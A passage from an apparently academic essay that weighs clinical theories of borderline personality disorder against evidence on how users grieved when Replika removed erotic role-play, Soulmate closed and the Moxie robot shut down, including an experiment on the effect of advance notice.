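The connected state looks like a good relationship, and the patient may call the therapist the best they have ever met. But the patient is still anxious about losing the therapist, and a trivial event can end the calm. In an example from Greiner and colleagues, the therapist looks at her watch to keep to her schedule. The patient notices at once and concludes that she cares less than they had imagined. The patient may then insult her or say less and less.

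Greiner and colleagues interpret both reactions as attempts to regain the connection. These reactions frighten or anger the therapist and make a real rejection more likely. But the patient is still listening, so the clinicians think this is when a therapist can help most.

If the therapist actually rejects them, patients can no longer reflect on what is happening. They may become paranoid because, in the clinicians' view, having a persecutor is better than having nobody. Patients in this paranoid state still hope for an ideal rescuer. In the despairing state, the most dangerous of the four states, they have lost that hope.

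The account by Greiner and colleagues is a clinical description that uses no patient data and does not test whether patients pass through the states in this order. In the diary study by Coifman and colleagues, views of other people became more polarised under interpersonal stress, which supports part of the account, but the study did not follow patients through a therapist's absence.

The account also fits some patients poorly. Blay, Benmakhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Case reports*, describe two 25-year-olds whose doctors had referred them for treatment of borderline personality disorder. The first, a man, met all nine criteria but said abandonment was not a big issue for him. A break-up had damaged his belief that he was great at everything, and he was mainly ashamed of failing. The second, a woman, met seven criteria and was most afraid of losing control. Two cases cannot show how common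 this is, but they suggest that an update could upset people with the same diagnosis for different reasons, one because the companion's colder replies hurt his pride and another because a company has changed part of her life without asking.

### Holidays, changes of therapist and the end of treatment

Clinicians have traditionally expected patients with the disorder to become aggressive and harm themselves when their therapist goes away. Stein, Corter and Hull (1996) found almost no research on this belief, so for *Impact of Therapist Vacations on Inpatients with Borderline Personality Disorder* they recorded how 41 inpatients behaved before, during and after their therapists' holidays. The rates of acting up and of physical complaints varied significantly across the three periods, but the rate of self-destructive behaviour did not.

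A therapist's holiday therefore seems to affect these patients, though less dramatically than clinicians had assumed. With only 41 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest change in self-destructive behaviour. The patients were also in hospital, where staff were always present. On Gunderson's account, this should protect them from the worst consequences of being alone, whereas a user who loses an AI companion at home may have nobody nearby. The finding about physical complaints is also relevant to these users, because someone who reacts to a loss with headaches or stomach pains may never mention the companion in a forum post.

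A permanent change of therapist is closer to replacing one AI model with another. In *Impact of therapist change after initial contact and traumatic burden on dropout*, Steuwe, Berg and colleagues (2017) studied 89 inpatients with at least three borderline criteria. They assumed that a change of therapist would make these patients more likely to drop out. The change came between an introductory briefing and the start of treatment, when patients hardly knew the first therapist, so the study cannot show how someone reacts to losing a therapist they have trusted for years. Dropout is also a crude measure, since a patient can stay in treatment and still grieve for the therapist who left.

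The evidence on the end of treatment is more encouraging. Medical Xpress' *The long-term effects of psychotherapy on borderline personality disorder* (2014) reports on a randomised trial of dialectical behaviour therapy in which the improvements in self-harm and hospital admissions lasted after treatment ended. If patients had done well only because they had a therapist to lean on, they should have got worse when therapy stopped. In what appears to be the same trial, Medical News Today reports that 2 patients who received the therapy were in hospital at some point during the 12 months of treatment, compared with 11 who received usual care. One of the two had already dropped out, and the other was a long-term inpatient when the therapy began.

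These results make it unlikely that most patients get much worse when they lose a therapist at the end of treatment. But these patients knew roughly when therapy would end, and it had taught them skills for coping on their own. Users have neither advantage when a company withdraws an AI companion overnight. A few patients may also have done badly without this showing in the group results, and someone may miss a therapist terribly without harming themselves or going into hospital.

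### The "favourite person"

People with borderline personality disorder have their own term, "favourite person", for the one individual they come to depend on, who may be a friend, a partner or a relative. In *The "favorite person" in borderline personality disorder*, Stein and Johnson (2025) analysed Instagram posts to arrive at a working definition. They define the favourite person as an insecure attachment figure who occupies someone's thoughts and arouses their fear of abandonment. People with the disorder see their favourite person as a rescuer and depend on them for emotional validation and even for their own sense of identity. Their mood reacts strongly to the favourite person, and they tend to hypermentalise, or read too much into what that person thinks and feels.

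The definition closely resembles Gunderson's idealised saviour, although it comes from people describing their own lives. In other accounts posted online, the relationship typically ends when the favourite person stops trying to meet the demands on them and drifts away. Instagram posts are weak evidence of how common this is, because researchers cannot confirm the writers' diagnoses and people with calm relationships have less reason to post.

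If a chatbot became someone's favourite person, its withdrawal could take away their main source of reassurance and part of their identity. Hours of use would be a poor measure of this dependence, since a user who spends twenty minutes a day with the only "person" who makes them feel real might depend on the chatbot more than one who chats for three hours for fun. Researchers would need to ask users whom else they turn to.

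### Comfort objects

Attachment to non-human things is not new in borderline personality disorder. Psychoanalysts use the term "transitional object" for a toy or blanket that comforts a child when a parent is absent. *Adult attachment to transitional objects and borderline personality disorder* (2012) suggests that patients tend to become strongly attached to such objects because they find it hard to be alone and to soothe themselves.

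Labbate and Benedek (1996), in *Bedside stuffed animals and borderline personality*, tested the link on a psychiatric ward. For a year, one of them checked the rooms for stuffed animals about once a week, without knowing the diagnoses of 80% of the patients. Of the 36 women who displayed one, 22 (61%) had borderline personality disorder, compared with 17% of all 447 women admitted in that period.

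The same numbers also show that a stuffed animal is weak evidence about its owner. If 17% of the 447 women had the disorder, that is about 76 women, of whom only 22 (29%) displayed a stuffed animal, compared with about 4% of the other women. A weekly check would tend to miss patients who stayed only a few days, so the true rates may differ.

*Transitional object use and borderline psychopathology* compared more groups, using interviews with 105 people about their past and present use of comfort objects. Borderline patients scored highest and patients with other personality disorders lowest, with healthy people and patients with schizophrenia in between. The researchers concluded that using comfort objects was not specific to borderline personality disorder. Someone's affection for a teddy bear or a chatbot is therefore not enough to infer the diagnosis.

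These findings make it plausible that people with the disorder would become attached to an AI companion, but they are little help in predicting how those people would react if it changed. A stuffed animal belongs to its owner and is the same every night. It cannot give a cold reply, so it offers comfort without the signs of rejection that, in Gunderson's account, trigger devaluation. An AI companion is also available at night, but it can say hurtful things.

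### How treatments prepare for absence

The simplest way to prepare a patient for a therapist's absence is to tell them in advance. If a therapist announces a holiday weeks ahead, the patient can talk about it and arrange other support, though they may also start worrying sooner. The holiday study did not compare patients who had notice with patients who had none, so it is not direct evidence that notice helps.

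Therapists also agree limits with the patient at the start, such as when the patient can contact them and what will happen in a crisis. *Therapeutic alliance and dropout in patients with borderline pathology* cites an early study by Yeomans and colleagues, which suggested that a good working relationship and the therapist's work on a treatment contract help prevent dropout. It also cites a meta-analysis across many disorders, in which patients who had a weaker relationship with their therapist were more likely to drop out (d = 0.55, a medium-sized difference). This doesn't prove that a better relationship keeps patients in treatment, because patients who already want to leave may rate their therapist poorly.

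Gunderson recommended that therapists be reliably available, but not excessively so. Dialectical behaviour therapy applies a similar idea through telephone coaching. Patients can ring their therapist between sessions for brief help with using a skill, within limits the therapist sets. Someone who is panicking at home might ring, agree to try a breathing exercise, and hang up after five minutes. They get some reassurance and practise managing without the therapist. Trials support the therapy as a whole, but they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the calls.

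Some treatments include a planned ending. In *Undoing Self-Contempt in Borderline Personality Disorder*, patients received brief Good Psychiatric Management, based on Gunderson's account, once a week for four months. In the last session, patient and therapist reviewed the treatment and decided what should come next, and some patients went on to further therapy. The study compared this treatment with another that also lasted four months, so it could not establish whether the final session made the ending easier.

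When a patient becomes angry, Greiner and colleagues advise the therapist to say that they will stay, that they do not think the patient really wants them to leave, and that they want to understand what has happened. The therapist's instinct may instead be to fall silent or take a break. *Psychotherapy for suicidal patients with borderline personality disorder*, an expert review of five therapies, similarly describes a therapist who shows concern without getting emotional and who explains what they meant when the patient has misunderstood. This advice rests mainly on clinical experience, and it fits the trust game, in which healthy players won back a wary partner with a generous gesture. A company could copy parts of it, such as an honest explanation, but it cannot respond to each user's anger in a notice sent to thousands.

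### Timing and triggers

Gunderson's account narrows the second prediction, that users will devalue the companion. Patients devalue a therapist mainly while the therapist is still there and seems to be withdrawing. By the same reasoning, users would be most hostile when a companion still answers but has become colder, or after its closure is announced but before it happens. Once the companion has gone, they would become suspicious, distract themselves impulsively and look for a rescuer, possibly another chatbot.

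It also suggests that a very small change can be enough. For a user, the equivalent of a therapist's glance at a watch might be a shorter greeting or a missing pet name. The size of a software update is therefore a poor guide to how much it will hurt.

Patients in the threatened state insult the therapist partly to win back their attention, so anger and urgent efforts to undo the loss may occur together. A user who calls the companion heartless and a minute later begs it to remember them would fit this account well. Researchers who sort posts into "angry" and "pleading" might count this one reaction as two.

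Researchers would also need to observe users before, during and after a disruption, as Stein, Corter and Hull did with patients. If they start on the day a service closes, they may miss the most hostile phase. The holiday study found no significant change in self-harm, so researchers should not assume it will increase, but they cannot rule out an increase among people who face the loss alone.

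## Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023

According to Gunderson, patients are most hostile while the person they depend on is still there but seems to be withdrawing. Users of the companion app Replika were in much the same position in February 2023. Their companions still answered every message but suddenly refused any sexual intimacy.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that on 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection regulator told Replika to stop using Italian users' data at once, because of reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Replika's parent company, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. Luka tightened the app's age checks and, without warning users, removed erotic role-play worldwide. This paid feature had let users flirt and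 exchange sexual messages with their companions.

Companions that had always joined in erotic role-play now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why their companions had changed or how long it would last. Some wrote of sexual rejection and heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to crisis lines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the regulator's order, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companion. The regulator fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app is still banned in Italy (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*).

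Users of the free version, which had never included erotic role-play, also complained that the update had changed their companions' personalities. About half of Replika users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, so for many, a refusal came from a partner or spouse.

### How attached the users were

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed Replika users, analysed their Reddit posts and ran experiments. They released the work as a preprint, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published a later version in 2026 as *Mourning the loss of AI companions*.

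In the first survey, 101 members of Replika forums on Reddit rated eight relationships: their Replika, a close friend, a close relative, a colleague, an acquaintance, a stranger, an app and a brand. For each one, they reported how much they could count on it when things went wrong and how satisfied they were with the relationship. They also showed how close they felt by choosing one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. On all three measures, they rated Replika higher than a close friend and every other relationship except the close relative.

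The result may reflect the users' social lives as much as their companions. Users felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people. Users who had a romantic relationship with their Replika or held a lifetime subscription felt closer to it than other users did. By contrast, ChatGPT users in a similar study ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships, according to De Freitas.

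The second survey asked 120 Replika users to imagine, in turn, that seven things had ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. Participants rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, then whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. The researchers chose this order so that people would not use the questions about mourning to express mere annoyance.

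Users rated how much they would mourn losing their Replika at 64 out of 100, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet, the only loss rated higher. Replika stood out less on expected disappointment, where it scored 75, about the same as a favourite app and not significantly more than a game character or a car.

These answers are forecasts, and people can misjudge how they will feel. Participants also imagined that a companion had disappeared, whereas Luka kept the companion and changed its behaviour. Expected mourning was more closely related to how many hours a week people spent with something than to what kind of thing it was. Someone comparing heavy and light users after an update could easily mistake this effect of use for an effect of personality.

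### What users posted

De Freitas and colleagues studied how users reacted to the removal by collecting 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. They used language models trained to recognise sentiment to classify each post by emotion and as positive, negative or neutral.

Before 3 February, users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards they wrote 141 negative and 60 positive. Users were posting four times as much overall, so the sixfold rise in negative posts overstates the reaction. Negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% of all posts.

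Users might have become gloomier that February for some unrelated reason, so the researchers made the same comparison for 2022. The daily share of negative posts fell by one percentage point after 3 February 2022, but rose by 11 points after the same date in 2023. After Luka released another update, Ask Replika, in June 2023, the share fell by four points. The reaction was therefore specific to the February update.

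The share of negative posts was above its earlier level on nearly every day until the end of February. The data stop there, so they do not show when the reaction faded.

Sadness was the most common emotion after the update, at about 43 posts a day, but the difference from surprise (34), fear (31) and anger (30) was not statistically significant. This mixture is closer to what people feel after a sudden break-up than to the predominant anger and disgust one would expect if users had mainly turned on their companions. De Freitas and colleagues compare the update to a divorce in which one partner unexpectedly rejects the other, which causes great distress even in people with no disorder.

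The automatic sorting was imprecise. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts classified as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness. In 60 posts the sadness concerned changes to the companion, and in 40 the user felt they had lost it altogether. Posts classified as joyful also increased, which the researchers had not expected. Many were jokes about the companion's erratic behaviour, ways round the filter, declarations of loyalty or fond memories.

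Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. These posts show that some users were in distress, but not whether anyone had a disorder or had been unwell before the update. They were also a small minority, even in forums where people had come to discuss the update.

### The sense that the companion is someone else

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. The idea comes from research on how people judge whether someone remains the same person over time, which drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiments. In these studies, people considered moral character and personality more important to identity than memories or desires. They judge relatives with neurodegenerative diseases in the same way. A father who forgets his children's names still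 seems like himself if he is as kind as ever, but he may seem like a stranger if he turns cruel, even with his memory intact.

After the change, a Replika kept its name, face and stored memories, but it treated the user differently and refused intimacy. In a supplementary experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, participants thought a companion's identity changed more when it lost erotic role-play or became cold than when it lost its facial expressions.

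Real users reacted in a similar way. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes a survey by the same group shortly after the February update. The more users thought their companion's identity had changed, the more mourning and the worse mental health they reported. The survey cannot show whether the perceived change or the distress came first, because users who were already low might have found the companion's replies stranger than contented users did.

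Identity discontinuity complicates the second prediction, that users will come to see the same companion as all bad. A user who feels that an impostor has replaced the companion can be furious with the impostor and still think as highly of the original companion as before.

Kernberg's followers could call this splitting, because the user protects the good image of Replika by blaming everything bad on an impostor. They may be right about some users, but Luka had changed the software, so a user could reach the same conclusion without any psychological defence. A researcher would need to know how users remembered the old Replika to tell these two explanations apart. Someone who misses it but recalls that it was often dull or forgetful has a mixed view, which is the opposite of splitting.

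The uncertainty after 3 February probably made grieving harder. *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (De Freitas and Cohen, 2025) names ambiguous loss as one of the risks of strong attachment to such apps. This is a loss without a clear ending, because the lost one is partly present or might return. Both were true of Replika, since users could still open the app and see the familiar face, but did not know whether the old companion would come back.

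### Experiments with imagined updates

Reddit posts cannot prove that an update caused the grief, so De Freitas and colleagues ran two experiments in which companion app users imagined a change to their own companion. Most of the 320 participants in the first experiment considered their companion a friend and did not pay for a subscription, so they were probably less attached than members of the Replika forums.

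The researchers told some participants that the companion was exactly the same after an update, and others that it had lost interest in deep conversation, turned down attempts to spend time together and become cold. Half of each group also read that the company allowed users to go back to the original companion. In the second experiment, each of 302 participants imagined no change, a companion that understood language much better, or one that could talk to thousands more people at once. In the last version, the companion was talking to over 8,000 other users and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them.

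| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 8 |
| First | No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| First | Colder companion | 51 |
| First | Colder companion, with the option to go back | 39 |
| Second | No change | 14 |
| Second | Better understanding of language | 21 |
| Second | Talks to thousands and loves hundreds | 40 |

Participants mourned when the companion became cold, even though nothing sexual had been removed. The option to restore the earlier version reduced mourning by about a quarter, but mourning remained far higher than when the companion had not changed. Participants with this option still rated identity discontinuity at 70 if the companion had become cold, compared with 23 if it had stayed the same. A company that wants to avoid hurting its users would therefore do better to leave the companion's manner alone than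 to change it and offer restoration.

The option to return to the earlier version slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed. The researchers suggest that it made participants suspect a hidden difference between the versions. A company that announces such an option may therefore worry users who had not noticed any change.

How the option works is less certain. The researchers planned to test whether it comforted people who already felt that the companion was someone else. They found instead that it made people less likely to feel this in the first place, but they changed their analysis after seeing the data. They also measured identity discontinuity and mourning at the same time, so the experiment does not show that one causes the other.

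In the second experiment, participants agreed that both new versions were more capable than the old one. They still mourned more after either change than after none, and most when the companion had hundreds of other lovers. This resembles the Cyberball study, in which patients with borderline personality disorder felt as good as healthy people did only when the other players favoured them. A companion that loves 600 other people does not favour its user. But the researchers had not selected participants in the companion experiment for any disorder, so people need not have borderline personality disorder to mind sharing a companion's love.

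### Devaluation, or a fair judgement of a worse product

De Freitas and colleagues found what they call devaluation, in the marketing sense of the word, both on Reddit and in the experiments. They compare Replika's users with Coca-Cola drinkers who disliked New Coke, and treat it as well established that customers value a product less after an unwelcome change.

The word "refund" appeared in 3 Reddit posts before the update and 321 after it, a rise from 0.1% to 3.3% of posts. Posts about Luka, the brand and the money users had paid also expressed anger and disgust. In the experiments, participants rated their agreement with two statements designed to measure how much the update had lowered the product's value. Such averages cannot show whether many users think somewhat less of the new version or a few consider it worthless.

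Much of this was evidently a fair judgement of a worse product. A subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, and Luka had removed one of the features it paid for. Someone who bought a lifetime subscription in January and asked for a refund in February had a sensible consumer complaint, whether or not they felt anything for the companion.

Clinical devaluation would mean turning against the companion itself. Neither a count of refund requests nor the two survey statements can detect that.

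Better evidence comes from a study by Arelí Rocha, a doctoral student at the Annenberg School for Communication, who read several years of discussions on the Replika forum (Reissman, *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*). After the update, users described their companions as "lobotomized" and resented the scripted refusals, which sounded corporate and sometimes legal. But they told one another to be gentle with their Replikas and to reassure them that the messages were not their fault.

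Many of these users saw Luka and the companion as separate. They believed a filter was rewriting the companion's messages into ones it would not have wanted to send. Some threatened to delete the app while still having feelings for the chatbot. Their hostility was directed at the company, which is strong evidence against the second prediction for these users. However, Rocha did not count how many users held this attitude, and those who had come to despise their companions may have left the forum.

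The same users' reactions offer some support for the first prediction, that people will see the companion as all good. In Story and colleagues' model, someone convinced that a friend is good looks for outside causes when the friend behaves badly. Replika's users did this when they blamed the company for the companion's refusals, but they were largely right. The belief that the companion secretly wanted something else goes beyond the evidence. It may be a sign of idealisation, or just the ordinary habit of talking about a character as if it had wishes.

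### The comparison with GPT-5

De Freitas and colleagues added a second event to the published version of the study, OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Users reportedly found the new model colder and less flattering than the one they were used to. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each change.

According to Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The preprint's daily averages give a starting share of 25% for Replika, about twice Boles's figure, so the size of the rise depends on which posts researchers include and how they classify them. Both sets of figures show a large reaction to Replika's update.

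Replika and ChatGPT users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. These percentages are much higher than the 0.65% in the preprint because they exclude everyone who did not write about losing an attachment. De Freitas notes that in both communities, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to report poor mental health and to long for the old version.

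The stronger reaction at Replika fits the idea that closer relationships lead to more grief. But the two events differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of attachment. OpenAI had advertised the new model in advance, while Luka gave no warning. After its update, Replika explicitly refused sexual role-play, whereas GPT-5 was only cooler in tone. People also visit a ChatGPT forum to discuss programming or homework, so grieving users may have been a smaller share of its posters.

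### What happened after the restoration

The third prediction, that users will make urgent efforts to undo the loss, has some support. Users shared ways around the filter within weeks of the update. *After the lights go out*, a study of a chatbot shutdown on the Chinese platform Weibo, cites earlier research in which Replika users adapted to changes, moved to other services or tried to recreate the relationship. Nobody has shown that these efforts were more desperate than those of other people who want a partner back.

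The restoration on 24 March should have been a good test of the fourth prediction, that users will idealise the companion again when the company brings it back. Luka's chief executive promised to return users' partners exactly as they had been, and users had been without them long enough to form a new opinion. If users had been splitting, some of them should have switched from contempt to adoration within days. Users with a mixed view would have been relieved but would probably have kept complaining about the companion's usual faults.

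Neither version of the Reddit study covers this moment. The preprint's main data end in February, and the published analysis ends in early March, 30 days after the update. The only later posts come from the comparison with Ask Replika, a June update, and they begin about seven weeks after the restoration. The share of positive posts rose by three points after the June update, but the study reports only the change, so it is unclear whether users were happy with their restored companions by then.

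The evidence from Replika does not show whether restoring a companion brings idealisation back. In the experiment with an option to go back, participants only imagined having the choice, and nobody used it or met the old companion again. The experiment suggests that a promise of restoration softens grief, which is true of most losses.

Even restoring the old Replika exactly might not have restored users' relationships with it, because they now knew that Luka could change their companion overnight. De Freitas suggests that such unreliable support may make people anxious about an attachment. Users who kept checking in April whether the old Replika was still there might have had good reason to, whatever their personality.

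A researcher studying a future restoration should ask users to describe the companion's faults as well as its virtues before the change, during it and after the return. Story and colleagues' model predicts that people who split will name many faults during the change and almost none before or after. Comparing users whom Luka allowed to go back with those it didn't would help little, because anyone who joined after 1 February had known the old Replika for two days at most.

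The Replika studies cannot test the fifth prediction, about borderline traits, because none of them measured those traits. De Freitas told Boles that the reactions might stem partly from differences between people, such as having fewer friends offline, and partly from the apps' design. He expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person. If he is right, judging by forum posts would overstate how much an update hurts most users, and it still would not show which users are hurt most.

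## The closure of Soulmate in 2023, and what advance notice does

In September 2023, seven months after Replika's update, users of a smaller app called Soulmate lost their AI companions altogether. The company that owned the app had changed hands, and users had about a week's notice that the app would close. The companions had not turned cold or refused anything, so they disappeared without first seeming to reject anyone.

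Only a few thousand people were still using Soulmate, according to Al-Sibai in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Many of them had come from Replika when it removed erotic role-play, and some had stayed after Replika brought it back. Do and colleagues judge that the company gave adequate notice but no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, a refund or mental health support.

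### What users told Jaime Banks

Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the coming closure online. She got ethics approval within about 24 hours and posted a request on their forum, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. Her study, *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), draws on 58 users' written descriptions of the experience, collected around the time of the shutdown. The timing matters because, on Gunderson's account, people are most hostile between learning of a loss and suffering it. A survey a few months later would have relied on users' memory of that week.

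Lai (2026) explains in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that users described the end of the relationship as the deletion of a product, a departure like a breakup, or a death. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) add in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that users moved between these descriptions, so the descriptions do not divide users into three types. Do and colleagues report that most participants found the closure both an emotional and a technological event, and often spoke of a literal or metaphorical death.

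How users coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Lai reports that they variously saw it as a person, an idea, data, a platform or just a function. Those who felt it could exist elsewhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who felt it belonged only to Soulmate grieved its death as irreversible.

Reactions also varied in strength. Syracuse University, which gives the number of participants as 60, reports that a few were merely disappointed and others deeply distraught. One man told Banks he felt he was losing the love of his life. Users knew the companion was not a real person, but said their feelings about the connection were real.

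Many participants had subscribed after a loss or a period of isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic. None of this amounts to borderline personality disorder, and loneliness alone could make the closure hurt more. The participants had answered a request on a forum for Soulmate users, so they were probably more attached than the average subscriber.

Banks worries that people in deep grief will get no support if others do not accept their loss as legitimate. Psychologists call this disenfranchised grief. A colleague who would offer sympathy after a divorce may laugh at someone crying over an app. Soulmate's users turned to one another instead, and one woman set up a support group on Zoom.

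### A companion that ends without changing

Clinical theories disagree about how someone prone to splitting would react to such a closure. Story and colleagues' model implies that a user convinced the companion is good would keep idealising it and direct any anger at the company, because Soulmate's companions behaved as they always had and the sale was an obvious outside cause.

The abandonment criterion allows for a different reaction. A user could take the closure as personally as a cancelled plan, feel that the companion had chosen to leave, and become hostile towards it in the last week, even if it was still as affectionate as before.

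The known accounts of Soulmate's users fit the first prediction better. They posted digital memorials and commissioned portraits of their companions. The woman with the Zoom group cried all night when she heard the news, and held a farewell ritual she had devised herself the day before the app closed. The man who told Banks he was losing the love of his life hoped his companion could come back. None of them seems to have decided that the companion had been cruel or false. The users who spoke of a departure come closest to feeling abandoned, but people can be heartbroken over a breakup without despising the person who left.

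Users' affection for their companions in Soulmate's last week is still poor evidence of idealisation. Mourners at a funeral leave out faults they knew the dead person had, and a memorial to a chatbot is likely to be just as selective. Some of Banks's participants found the companion a more satisfying friend than the people they had known. They may have been idealising it, or comparing it fairly with people who had treated them badly.

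A closure is also a weak test of the second prediction, that users will come to see the companion as all bad. Someone with an ordinary, mixed view of a companion would mourn it and perhaps resent the company, but so could someone who idealised it, because the closure gave them no reason to think worse of the companion. An update that makes a companion colder is a better test, since it gives users a reason to turn against the companion itself.

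### Recreating a lost companion

Soulmate's week of notice gave users time to try to save their companions. When one married man heard about the closure, he asked his companion questions and used the answers to build an imitation of her on another app, Kindroid. In the backstory he wrote for her there, a hurricane had destroyed the developers' offices, and he went looking for her and found her inside Kindroid. He told a reporter that she had picked up where they left off. Other users moved their companions to Paradot or Chai. The woman who held the ritual had asked her companion whether she should copy it to another app, and it told her not to.

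People do this after updates as well as closures. Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions and used a language model to pick out those that seemed to be about an ending or a disruption. They read about 800 of these in rounds, until new posts added nothing to their categories. Users wrote about transferring a companion's "essence", meaning things like a summary of its character, saved conversations, personality prompts or stored memories.

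These materials do not include the underlying model, so a copy on another service may differ from the original. One user in the study had "partially" reincarnated a companion on Google's Gemini.

Repeated attempts can also prolong the distress. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, whereas those who thought it was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. One user kept loading old conversations and letters into a chatbot despite knowing that the result would go wrong again, and called the cycle an addiction. The researchers cannot tell whether hope prolonged people's distress or the most distressed people were least able to give up hope. A closure should in principle be easier to accept than Replika's update, because the service is plainly gone, but the possibility of making a copy brings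 back some of the uncertainty of an ambiguous loss.

These efforts fit the third prediction, that users will urgently try to undo the loss. The clinical account assumes that users fear being left, but some may fear for the companion instead. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. The paper suggests that AI companions tend to make people protective. Someone who spends the last week copying a companion to another app might be trying to rescue a friend.

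Whether a copy also supports the fourth prediction, that users will idealise a substitute, depends on how users see the copy. Gunderson's patients look for a new saviour after the old one has failed them. The man on Kindroid was trying to keep the same companion, which had not failed him. The users who left Replika for Soulmate are closer to Gunderson's pattern, since they were unhappy with one companion and took up another. But changing apps does not show that they thought the new companion was faultless.

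### The Moxie robot

Children lost a companion when Embodied ran out of money in 2024. The company made Moxie, a $799 robot that used an AI model to chat with children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent ones, and help them practise social skills such as taking turns. Advertising for such robots typically avoids the word "robot" and calls them friends or companions, according to *I don't Want You to Die* (2025). Moxie depended on the company's servers. Without them, it could do little more than blink, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*

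Embodied announced the shutdown in advance. It later introduced OpenMoxie, a community project meant to preserve the robot's basic functions, which gave families a possible way to keep it working that Soulmate's users lacked. Some children may already have said goodbye to a robot that their parents then managed to keep.

Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, studied Embodied's public messages and what users posted online about the shutdown. They concluded that the company had missed important chances to prepare families for the robot's last conversations, and that parents had to do the emotional and technical work and explain what was happening. This qualifies the judgement of Do and colleagues, who count Moxie among the closures with adequate notice, because an email can give parents the date but someone still has to tell a young child that a friend will soon stop talking.

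Parents posted videos of confused, crying children saying goodbye, and some children pleaded for someone to save their friend. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* reports that some customers mourned the robot while others angrily demanded refunds. Videos like these make children seem more upset overall than they were, because few parents would film a child who wasn't upset.

The children's pleas resemble the urgent efforts that the clinical account predicts, but young children commonly protest when they lose someone or something they love. The children lost a friend that their parents had paid for, whereas a Soulmate subscriber was both friend and customer, and could grieve and want a refund on the same day.

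The makers of Jibo, an earlier home robot, programmed it to say goodbye before its servers closed. It told its owners that it had enjoyed their time together and performed a last dance, according to *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020). A farewell like this gives a family a definite moment to say goodbye and spares parents some of the explaining, though it might also upset a child who had barely understood that the robot was shutting down.

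### An experiment with a warning

Neither closure shows whether notice made the loss easier, because all the users had notice. Comparing Soulmate with Replika would not settle it either, because Soulmate disappeared while Replika changed. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of notice directly by having 26 people talk to an AI companion, then ending the interaction either suddenly or after a warning.

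Participants who had a warning reported a significantly weaker sense of loss (p = .011), and the difference was largest for sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = .252). The researchers also found no short-term commercial disadvantage to giving a warning, so a company would have little reason not to give one.

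The benefit of advance notice seemed greater for people who felt a strong parasocial bond, a one-sided sense of relationship with someone or something that cannot truly return it. Kim and colleagues report that, among these people, those who had a warning felt on average about one and a half standard deviations less loss than those who did not (d = −1.55). The difference was smaller among the others (d = −0.81), although anything beyond 0.8 usually counts as large.

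The experiment had only 26 participants, so the comparison between those two effects is very uncertain. If they were divided evenly, each of the four groups had six or seven people. The true effect could then be anywhere from about −2.8 to −0.3 for the more attached and from about −1.9 to 0.3 for the less attached, by a standard approximation. These ranges overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a warning helps, but much weaker evidence that it helps attached people most.

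The result would also be hard to apply directly to Soulmate. People have no shared history with a companion they talk to for an experiment, and losing it has little effect on them the next day. A strong parasocial bond also does not imply borderline traits. People with those traits might benefit more than others from a warning because it rules out a sudden rejection, or less because they spend the remaining time in dread.

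### Notice and preparation

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) observes that illness, growing distance or dwindling contact usually softens human losses. It describes the withdrawal of an artificial companion as abrupt and unannounced, with no possibility of reunion. Soulmate and Moxie were exceptions because their companies announced the end, and OpenMoxie offered some families a kind of reunion. However, neither company reduced contact gradually, and users could talk as much as they liked until the service stopped.

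Users who get advance notice still feel the first shock, but they feel it before the companion disappears. The Soulmate user who cried all night could still talk to her companion at the time. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a user in China for whom the announcement of a companion's closure felt like a breakup after almost two years together. A patient whose therapist gives notice can talk about the ending in the remaining sessions, but users have to cope alone when a company only announces a date.

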